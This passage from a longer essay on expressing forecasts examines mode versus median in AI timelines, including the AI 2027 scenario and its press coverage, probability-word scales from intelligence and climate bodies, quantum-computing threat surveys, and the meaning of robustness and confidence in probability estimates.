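The most probable single year is 2028, which falls in the current term, but the most probable term is the next one. Both results come from the same curve. The current term averages about 9.3 percent a year and the next about 8.8 percent, but the next has the higher total because it covers four years, while only three years of the current term were left in January 2026. A forecaster who used single years up to January 2037 and one open-ended bin after that would find the open-ended bin the most probable, at 24 percent. The year 2028 has at most 17 percent, because the 10th percentile falls in 2027 and so at least 10 of the current term's 27 points come before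 2028.

The mode also depends on the forecaster's time scale. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 10 to 20 years away is as wide as the interval from 100 to 200. Later intervals contain more years and therefore more probability, so the peak moves later. The table shows this effect, in years from today, for the four curves from the previous section, all of which give a 10 percent chance within 20 years.

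| Shape | Peak on a calendar scale | Median | Mean | Peak on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly rising hazard | 44 | 51 | 55 | 62 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 27 | 72 | 119 | 72 |
| Constant hazard | 0 | 132 | 190 | 190 |
| Laplace-type | 0 | 180 | infinite | 180 |

With a constant hazard, the most probable moment is right now on a linear time axis and 190 years away on a logarithmic one. The median is 132 years on both, because changing the axis doesn't change the order of the dates. The Laplace-type curve assigns no probability to the technology never arriving, but its mean is still infinite because the chance of non-arrival shrinks too slowly over time for the area under it to be finite.

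On the calendar scale, all four curves have the mode first, then the median, then the mean. Technology forecasts usually have this order because they are *skewed to the right*, since the milestone could be centuries away but can't arrive before today. Probability far out in the tail pulls the median later without moving the peak. The mode can still come after the median in some forecasts. If a forecaster spreads 55 percent evenly over the next 20 years and puts 30 percent on year 21, when a large reactor is due to start up, the median falls in year 19 and the mode in year 21.

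### A scenario set in 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The first large step comes in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

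The authors' own forecasts for this milestone were later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, describes two models. One extends the trend in the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of a benchmark of research tasks, then adds time for the abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic then adjusted for what the models left out, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own figures. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds Kokotajlo's median and more exact dates for the models.

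| Superhuman coder, as of April 2025 | Median | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task-length model, Lifland's inputs | August 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Benchmark model, Lifland's inputs | December 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, overall | 2028 | – |
| Jurkovic, overall | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland, overall | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch forecasters, overall | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

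None of these medians is as early as March 2027, although the date started out as a median. In comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025), Kokotajlo explains that the team set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began. Further modelling and new evidence pushed the median to 2028 before publication. The team considered moving the whole story a year later but decided that it would take too long and change none of the implications. The title kept the year 2027, which by then was Kokotajlo's mode.

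### What the newspapers compared

At the end of 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before then. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had changed. A Guardian story, republished in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo was rolling back a "timeline for AI doom", though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. TechCentral.ie wrote that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

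The AI Futures Project published a correction later that month because some newspapers had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Four newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old mode with a date from the new model. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. All four had treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but it came from Lifland's inputs.

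How far Kokotajlo's AGI forecast seems to have moved depends heavily on the choice of statistic. The table counts a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as Lifland does in the correction.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |

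The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Lifland's median for AGI had moved even further than Kokotajlo's, from 2031 to the start of 2035. Their mistake was to present a shift of three to five years in the group's model as one man giving up a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at the time was late 2029, not the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028.

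The authors are partly to blame. They concede in the correction that the comparison was "tricky" to get right because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. When a commenter asked whether they had contacted the papers, the AI Futures Project answered that it had written to each paper's contact address. One replied and denied that its article contained an error.

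### Median inputs and the median result

The date on the model's website came from a single run with every uncertain input set to its median, so it wasn't a median either, even of Lifland's forecast. Users can instead draw all the inputs at random, run the model thousands of times, and take the median of the resulting dates, which is called a *Monte Carlo* simulation. According to the correction, the two methods can give significantly different dates.

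Suppose a technology needs five steps, one after another, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking six. The median for each step is one year, so a single model run using those medians gives a total of five years. But all five steps are quick in only about 8 percent of simulations (0.6⁵). The median simulation has two slow steps and takes 15 years.

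The difference shrinks when the steps are quick or slow together. If a single random draw made all five quick or all five slow, there would be a 60 percent chance of finishing in five years, and the two methods would agree. Lifland and Jurkovic used a positive correlation in their benchmark model because if one ability proves hard to achieve, others probably will too. Their inputs were still very lopsided. Lifland's median estimate was that AI would need six months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to learn to work without automatic feedback. His 80 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months, or from about five months below the median to 39 above it. His medians for the seven gaps in the model add up to about 42 months, and without the correlation the median of the total would be well above that.

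### The most likely next step

Some readers raised a version of this problem with the story itself. If it was written by choosing the most likely next event at each point, its date would be too early. In the five-step example, one year is both the most likely and the median duration of each step, so a story written this way ends after five years, although the most likely total is 15 years.

Lifland describes a related problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Suppose something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It then has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years, but a writer who picks the most likely event for each month will never include it, so the story will be too normal. The story will also finish too early if it leaves out wars, failed training runs and chip shortages, or too late if it leaves out unexpected breakthroughs.

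Lifland says the team tried to avoid this, but didn't work out exactly what they were optimising for and probably should have included more strange events. They aimed to give their best guess on the largest questions, such as the date and whether the AI's goals match what people want, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

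The argument from likely steps mostly fails as an objection to the year 2027, because the authors didn't reach that year by adding steps together. They took it from Kokotajlo's median, and later found that 2027 was among the most likely years in both of their models. The objection is stronger against the sequence of events after March 2027, where the authors had to place several milestones within months of each other, and a delay to any of them would delay the rest.

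### Did the date mislead people?

The harshest critic of the timeline models, who writes as titotal, complained that a gripping story combined with rigorous-looking research gave readers too much confidence in the forecast. Titotal added that none of the story's authors had 2027 as their median and that they were arguing only that it was plausible. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post said that most people they had talked to outside AI research were very surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story.

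According to Kokotajlo, the first footnote on the AI 2027 site had disclosed that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's dates, and it described the story as "something like our mode". Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This means faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities, or the 20th percentile of the arrival date. Kokotajlo also explained the difference between median and mode to the journalist Kevin Roose, and didn't expect people to make so much of it.

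In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project defends 2027 as a plausible year, citing its models and the many researchers at AI companies who agree. It also accepts that the models had errors. Fixing them moved the task-length model's median, on Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. In November 2025 the group added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been its modal year at publication and that its medians were "somewhat longer".

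One of the co-authors has argued that a scenario can fairly use the mode if that date lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. March 2027 probably falls within that range for Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, and perhaps for Lifland, whose 10th percentile was 2026. It looks too early for the FutureSearch forecasters, whose 10th percentile was in 2027.

The date was defensible for a story, and the authors didn't hide what it meant. But they put the year in the title and explained it in a footnote, which far fewer people read. Someone who heard only the name "AI 2027" would naturally take 2027 as the year the authors expected. The note they added in November 2025 would have done more good if they had included it in April.

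### Giving a range instead

Ord recommends against summarising such forecasts with a single year. He argues that if Kokotajlo said "four years", almost everyone would hear something like "between three and five", but Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance of arrival within one year and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25. Academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date from which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. Ord expects some of these complaints in 2027, with critics dismissing the scenario's authors and the wider community around them.

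People who give only a single year can also seem to disagree when they don't. One person may talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, and another may reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord's distribution is consistent with both, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord goes further and argues that nearly everyone *should* have a broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has good enough grounds to assume that the others are wrong. Many of these people also have broad distributions. Ord points to a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80 percent interval was at least 50 years wide.

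The argument from disagreement is persuasive for someone with no special knowledge, but weaker for someone with evidence that the others lack. The second argument has exceptions, including one that Ord quotes. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly come by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". This forecast is narrow, so it can be wrong in a way that Kokotajlo's broad one can't. A broad distribution can also have an early median, as Kokotajlo's does. Ord's advice to hold "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones therefore settles how spread out a forecast should be, but not where its median should be.

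This is also the main thing readers lose when a forecast gives a range without a single year. Kokotajlo gives a 76 percent chance of arrival by January 2037, but most people told only that the interval runs from one year to 25 would guess a middle of about 13 years, or 2039. A forecaster with the same interval and a median of 2040 would have a very different view of the next decade, and readers couldn't tell the two forecasts apart from the interval alone. Ord accepts that "no idea when it will happen" understates the information in the distribution, but prefers it to "four years".

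AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* makes a similar recommendation for surveys of AI researchers. It advises against reducing the results to the median year, and suggests reporting a 20 percent chance that it becomes feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This works well because each date keeps its probability. The paper's even shorter version, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, omits the probabilities. A reader could easily miss that this range leaves out 40 percent of the distribution, half of it before 2048.

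A specific year also has uses that a range doesn't. Lifland points out in the interview that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a concrete story gives other people something to disagree with and build on. A month-by-month account has to assume a specific year. A forecast, though, can give both a year and a range in one sentence, so there is little reason to choose between them. Kokotajlo's would be a 10 percent chance by some point in 2027, an even chance by the end of 2030, and more than a 10 percent chance that it still hasn't happened by 2050.

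## What do "likely" and "high confidence" add to a number?

Dario Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" gives a date but no numerical probability. Words like "almost certainly" and "likely" stand for probabilities, and intelligence agencies and climate scientists have published scales that match such words to numbers. "High confidence" and "moderate robustness" describe how well the evidence supports a probability, but readers often mistake them for the probability itself.

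### Scales for likelihood words

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65 percent. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that when Kent asked members of the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures from 20 to 80 percent.

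Kent later argued for using a few phrases consistently, each with its own range of odds. His 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* opens with an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance mission. The officer presents a new airfield as a fact, its military purpose as "almost certain", and its future expansion as "possible".

US intelligence analysts now choose from seven probability bands in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for its reports, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

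| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | – | – | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | – |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | – |
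| Exceptionally unlikely | – | – | 0–1% |

The scales conflict in places. A US analyst would call an 85 percent chance "very likely", but an IPCC author could only call it "likely". The IPCC's bands also overlap, because "likely" runs up to 100 percent. Strictly, "likely by 2040" in an IPCC report means that F(2040) is at least 0.66, while in ICD 203 it means that F(2040) is between 0.55 and 0.80. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a changingclimate.ca guide that follows the IPCC, adds that the bands have "fuzzy boundaries".

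Kent's bands leave gaps, so his scale has no word for a probability of 15 percent. His "almost certain" may also be weaker than people expect. After the economist Bryan Caplan wanted 10-to-1 odds in a bet about Iran's nuclear progress, a reader sent him Kent's scale, which Caplan reprints in *Converting Ordinary Language to Probabilities*. The reader was struck that "almost certain" centres on only 93 percent, or odds of about 13 to 1.

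Words cause particular trouble for low-probability forecasts, which matter in this field. A 10 percent chance of a transformative technology within 20 years is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 and IPCC scales and "almost certainly not" on Kent's. Each label fits its scale's definition, but a reader who sees only the words may dismiss a possibility the forecaster wanted people to take seriously.

### How readers interpret the words

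Michael Mastrandrea, who helped develop the IPCC scale, told Marketplace (2013), a US radio programme, that people give very different probabilities for "likely" or "very likely" if nobody defines the terms. Several experiments have measured this. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors meant. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50 percent than the official bands, even among those who could consult the IPCC's definitions.

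Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), which covered 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside each probability term, in the sentence itself, brought people's estimates closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

Readers interpret probability terms much more consistently with the intended meaning when the numeric range appears beside each term. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested ICD 203's terms on 924 people online. Some saw the range in brackets after each term, others could click to open a table of definitions or hover over the term to see its range, and a control group had no definitions. On average, 66 percent of interpretations matched the standard in the bracket group, against 32 percent in the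 control group. The clickable table and the hover note didn't improve agreement substantially. So a scale in an appendix probably helps little, and even with the range beside each term, about a third of interpretations fall outside it.

Readers who take probability words to mean something closer to 50 percent than the forecaster intended will think a long-range forecast is less certain about timing than it is. Suppose a forecaster calls a technology's arrival "very unlikely" by 2030 and "very likely" by 2060, meaning 10 and 90 percent. The forecaster is giving an 80 percent chance of arrival between those dates. A reader who takes the phrases to mean 25 and 75 percent will think the forecaster is giving only a 50 percent chance.

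Professionals agree more, at least on some words. In a CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts answered a questionnaire about expressions of probability, and 63 policy officers in the White House, State Department and Pentagon answered a simpler version. Respondents agreed satisfactorily on "likely", "probable", stronger phrases, and chances described as "good", "better than even" or "slight", but not on "possible".

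### "Almost certainly" by 2030, "likely" in 2027

Ord, writing for Forethought, quotes two statements by Amodei. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February he used "possibly" for the same years and "almost certainly" for 2030. The first statement could mean that 2026–2027 was the most probable two-year period, or that arrival in it was more likely than not. The second gives almost no information about those years, because "possibly" has no agreed meaning.

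"Almost certainly" is more useful because it puts F(2030) between 0.87 and 0.99 on Kent's scale, and between 0.95 and 0.99 in ICD 203. The median changes little across Kent's range. With a constant hazard from February 2025, 87 percent by the end of 2030 implies a median in early 2027, and 99 percent implies one at about the start of 2026. But the chance that Amodei's milestone comes after 2030 or never drops from 13 percent to 1 percent, so anyone planning for a late arrival needs to know which figure Amodei meant.

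In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They based the forecast mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. "Likely" means at least 55 percent in ICD 203, 63 percent on Kent's scale, where the word is "probable", and 66 percent on the IPCC's scale. All three figures are above 50 percent, so each author's median must fall by the end of 2027.

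They also gave a range of 35–65 percent for the chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI research is one of those tasks, so an author who gave 65 percent for this harder milestone would have to give at least 65 percent for the superhuman researcher by the same date, under the same conditions. A reader learns more about that author's forecast for the superhuman researcher from this number than from the word "likely" as ICD 203 defines it.

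### A survey that gives each word a band

The annual Quantum Threat Timeline survey combines words, numbers and several dates. It asks experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours, which would break the widely used RSA-2048 encryption. Experts pick one of seven answers for the chance of this happening within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have run the survey since 2019. They work for evolutionQ, which sells products for securing data against quantum computers, and they declare this interest.

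For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), 32 experts answered. The table gives their answers for two of the dates.

| Answer | Band used in averages | Experts, within 10 years | Experts, within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0–1% | 4 | 0 |
| Very unlikely | 1–5% | 11 | 1 |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 7 | 2 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30–70% | 5 | 10 |
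| Likely | 70–95% | 3 | 8 |
| Very likely | 95–99% | 2 | 7 |
| Extremely likely | 99–100% | 0 | 4 |

Each answer sets bounds on one person's F. An expert who picks "unlikely" for 10 years and "likely" for 20 puts F(10) between 0.05 and 0.30, and F(20) between 0.70 and 0.95. So between 40 and 90 percent of that expert's probability falls in the second decade.

Mosca and Piani chose uneven bands because experts can't be very precise about such questions, and because a rise from below 1 percent to between 1 and 5 percent matters more to someone managing a serious risk than a rise from just below 30 percent to just above it. One respondent wrote that the chance was "near-zero" within 10 years and "exactly zero" within five. Both answers fall in the lowest band, although they are different claims.

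Mosca and Piani combine the answers by averaging the lower ends of everyone's ranges and, separately, the upper ends. The 2024 figures below come from applying that rule to their published counts. The latest edition, their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 with answers from 26 experts.

| Years ahead | Average F, 2024 edition | Average F, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–14% | – |
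| 10 | 19–34% | 28–49% |
| 15 | 39–62% | 51–70% |
| 20 | 60–82% | – |
| 30 | 77–92% | – |

These bounds locate the median of the averaged curve without assuming anything about its shape. In the 2024 edition, even the upper bound is below 50 percent at 10 years and even the lower bound is above 50 percent at 20 years, so the median is between 10 and 20 years ahead. In the 2025 edition, it is between 10 and 15 years ahead. The other percentiles are less certain. In the 2024 edition, the 10th percentile could be less than five years ahead, and the 90th is more than 20 years ahead, with no upper limit.

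The widths of these ranges come from the bands, not from how far the experts disagree. If all 32 had answered "neither likely nor unlikely", the range would still have been 30–70 percent. The experts' actual estimates spread far beyond 19–34 percent, since four put the 10-year chance below 1 percent and two put it above 95 percent.

The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives an upper 10-year figure of 31 percent for 2023. That figure rose to 34 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in the latest edition. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, warns that with so few people and such wide bands, two or three experts changing their answers could produce a striking shift. This is a little exaggerated, because an expert who moves from "unlikely" to the middle band raises the upper average for 26 people by 1.5 points,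 so three of them would add less than 5 points. A change in the panel's membership could have a larger effect. If the experts who gave the six lowest answers in 2024 had dropped out, the upper figure would have risen from 34 to 42 percent without anyone changing their answer.

Even the people who run the survey don't always keep to its vocabulary. The web page for the 2025 edition calls arrival within 15 years "likely (51-70%)", but an expert who put the probability at 60 percent would have had to answer "neither likely nor unlikely". The page also calls 28–49 percent "quite possible", a term that isn't on the survey's scale.

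Other words in this field can be read in opposite ways. Mosca and Piani call their upper figures "optimistic" because they assume faster progress, but the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein points out that a late quantum computer is good news for security. He was replying to Kaveh Bashiri in the mailing-list thread *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Bashiri and Bernstein, 2025). Bashiri and co-authors had called a 16-year forecast "conservative", meaning that they expected such computers within 16 years "with high probability", and a reader had misunderstood them.

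One expert in the 2024 survey never gave a probability above 50 percent, explaining that within 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it. This person's F levels off at one half, with most of the remaining probability presumably on "never". The seven words could not have conveyed this without the expert's explanation.

### What "robust" adds to 10 percent

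In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) stated a level of robustness with each probability he gave for transformative AI within 20 years: "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson later compared his own estimate with this forecast for 2036.

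One interpretation is that the forecaster has a set of reasonable probabilities, and that 10 percent is the lowest. Philosophers call this *imprecise probability*. It changes the betting account of belief from the first section. If a ticket pays $1 when the technology arrives, someone whose set runs from 10 to 40 percent will buy it for 10 cents or less and sell it for 40 cents or more, but won't trade at prices in between. It is hard to decide which probabilities are reasonable enough to include. Karnofsky has two lower limits because demanding more certainty widens the set.

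Robustness can also mean how little the probability would move with more evidence, which is closest to Karnofsky's own explanation. He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1 percent.

Such claims have to fit the forecaster's current estimate. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that an investigation might lead to, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who expected to end up higher on average should already have gone higher. Suppose "fairly confident" means 75 percent and "highly confident" means 95 percent. The lowest possible average is then

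0.75 × 10% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.05 × 0% = 7.7%,

and the highest is about 77 percent. So on these figures someone could be fairly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 10 percent while currently believing only 8. Karnofsky's separate statement that he believes the probability is at least 10 percent therefore does add something.

"Confidence" can also describe the quality of the argument. In that sense, Karnofsky claimed only modest confidence. He thought the existing surveys of experts were mostly off-the-cuff, and he relied more on detailed discussions with a few technical advisers, including Amodei. He said that his view rested on many undocumented conversations and that he couldn't expect to convince readers fully. Outsiders had little to check, so his argument may have been better than they could tell.

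The same forecast can be high confidence under one of these meanings and low confidence under another. A physicist and a historian might both say that a technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. The physicist knows that the results of a decisive experiment are due next year. The experiment has a 10 percent chance of success. The technology's chance of arriving would rise to 91 percent if the experiment succeeded and fall to 1 percent if it failed. The historian starts from a vague impression of how often ambitious technologies succeed, and expects no news for years.

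| | Physicist | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 10% |
| Probabilities the forecaster considers reasonable | 10% only | 2–40% |
| Likely estimate a year from now | 1% or 91% | About 10% |
| Basis | A well-understood experiment | A loose comparison |

The historian's forecast is the robust one if "robust" means that it will stay the same over the next year. The physicist's is the robust one if the word means precise or well argued, or if it means able to survive a "maximally thorough investigation" of only the evidence that exists today, because the physicist has already used all of it. A forecaster who calls a number robust should therefore say whether it is robust to further thought, to existing evidence that nobody has examined, or to events that haven't happened yet.

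Karnofsky still put the probability of arrival by 2036 at more than 10 percent in 2021, after Open Philanthropy had commissioned several technical reports. On a constant hazard, five years without arrival would have reduced an exact 10 percent to about 7.6 percent, so keeping the same minimum implied slightly more optimism about the remaining 15 years. This is a weak test of his earlier figure, however, because an estimate can rise a long way without contradicting an "at least" claim.

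### Likelihood and confidence in official reports

The IPCC and US intelligence agencies both keep likelihood and confidence separate. Likelihood is the chance of a particular outcome. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree.

They had not always done this consistently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, one of the three working groups on the previous report had mostly used likelihood, while another had combined it with confidence. Confidence also had a numerical scale, with "very high confidence" meaning at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, which readers would naturally treat as another probability. A meeting at Stanford in July 2010 led to the new guidance, which does not assign numbers to confidence.

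US intelligence analysts tried two scales much earlier. According to a CIA history, in January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages on judgements in two of its main product lines and using letters to grade confidence in the source material. It later dropped the trial.

ICD 203 now bases confidence on an analyst's logic, evidence and understanding of the topic. It also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Karnofsky's "at least 10% with moderate robustness" would break that rule.

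The rule followed complaints from readers. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that assessments that combined likelihood and confidence in one sentence had confused senior officials. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to separate them in the most important products, and the 2015 directive extended the requirement to all other products. The confusion continued after the directive, which never defined the levels of confidence. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, so readers could learn little from that label.

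The same paper gives two examples with invented countries. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia. In the second, they judge with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, a combination the paper calls nonsensical.

If an analyst's current probability is 97 percent, the possible later estimates must average 97 percent. There can be at most a 6 percent chance that further evidence lowers the estimate to 50 percent or below, because any greater chance would pull the average under 97. An analyst who thinks the evidence could easily prove unreliable should therefore start with a less extreme number. A 50 percent forecast has no such limit and could easily become 10 or 90 percent.

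A 10 percent forecast has at most a one in five chance of later reaching 50 percent or more. But it can still fall a long way in relative terms. For example, it could have an 80 percent chance of dropping to 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of rising to 42 percent. So low confidence matters a great deal for long-range forecasts of 10 percent.

Analysts sometimes state their confidence but not a likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* quotes a US intelligence estimate that judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. This is a forecast of an arrival date, and readers might take "high confidence" to mean that F(2015) was perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Strictly, the phrase describes only the evidence. Taken literally, "will not" leaves no chance that Iran could do it by then, which the analysts surely didn't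 intend.

### What a range of probabilities can mean

The range "35–65 percent before 2028" in the AI Futures Project's update, which six people wrote, is similarly ambiguous. It could run from the most sceptical author's estimate to the most confident one's, or it could mean that each author found it hard to choose a figure between 35 and 65.

Willingness to bet distinguishes disagreement among the six authors from imprecision in each author's own estimate. If one author believes 35 percent and another 65, both should be happy to trade, at 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast comes true. If all six have the whole range in mind, none of them has a reason to trade at that price. A reader should ask what evidence would narrow the range if each author is imprecise, but if they disagree, the reader can ask what the most confident author knows that the most sceptical one doubts.

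The 28–49 percent range in the quantum survey comes from the bands on the questionnaire. A range may also describe where a forecaster expects the estimate to be after more research. None of these ranges can safely be substituted for another, and none is an interval for the arrival date.

Giving a range doesn't necessarily make a forecast robust either. Less than three months before the November update, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the authors, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That forecast came from a detailed model and a published distribution, and it still changed a lot when the next important piece of evidence arrived.

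### Are precise numbers warranted?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base costly policies on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three possible foundations for such an estimate. The first is past cases, which insurers use, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is a theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can test whether a person is good at judging events that are so rare or so far away.

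In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact probabilities in world politics add only arbitrary detail. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into coarser categories, including ones that matched the terms used by intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters, so the extra detail was not arbitrary.

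The usual measure of error in such work is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from rounding. If someone correctly believes 80 percent but can say only "likely", and a reader takes that as 67.5 percent, the middle of ICD 203's band, rounding adds about 0.016 to the unavoidable 0.16. The loss on one forecast is small but adds up over many.

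The formula also shows when rounding is harmless. If the forecaster's 80 percent is little better than a guess between 55 and 80, the true p could be on either side of 67.5, and rounding may even help. Friedman and colleagues showed that the detail in the tournament forecasters' numbers carried real information, but that finding may not extend to everyone who writes "37 percent."

Their result therefore refutes the general claim that probabilities for complex, one-off events are meaningless, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about testing. The tournament's forecasters could learn from regular scores on many questions that soon resolved, while someone who forecasts extinction has no such questions or scores. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability of extinction can't by itself justify a costly policy to people who don't share the judgement behind it.

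Their argument is weaker against forecasts of arrival dates, because these can draw on at least some past cases and measurable trends, and near-term milestones can test the models. Davidson's choice of comparisons was still largely subjective. Replacing "20 percent" with "unlikely" doesn't remove the problem, since both rest on the same judgement, and the word makes it harder for others to see what the forecaster believes or to find out later whether it was right.

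Friedman and colleagues found that the benefit of precision didn't depend on very short horizons, but most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so extending the result to 20-year forecasts is a large step. Muehlhauser found that earlier long-range forecasters seldom made forecasts clear enough to score, so there is little direct evidence to show whether the result holds over that period.

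One of the few exceptions is *Long-range Subjective-probability Forecasts of Slow-motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can evidently help on some subjects, even over 25 years. But forecasters can use the history of both these subjects to estimate how often change occurs, and they have much less evidence about a technology that has never existed.

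The evidence from short-range forecasts supports stating a number, because a number preserves whatever information the forecaster has. It gives much weaker support for fine distinctions decades ahead. Karnofsky's choice of 10 percent and 1 percent fits this pattern, because a tenfold difference is large enough to matter even when the evidence is poor. Few people could defend a choice between 10 and 12 percent for an event 20 years away.

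## Does the way the question is asked change the answer?

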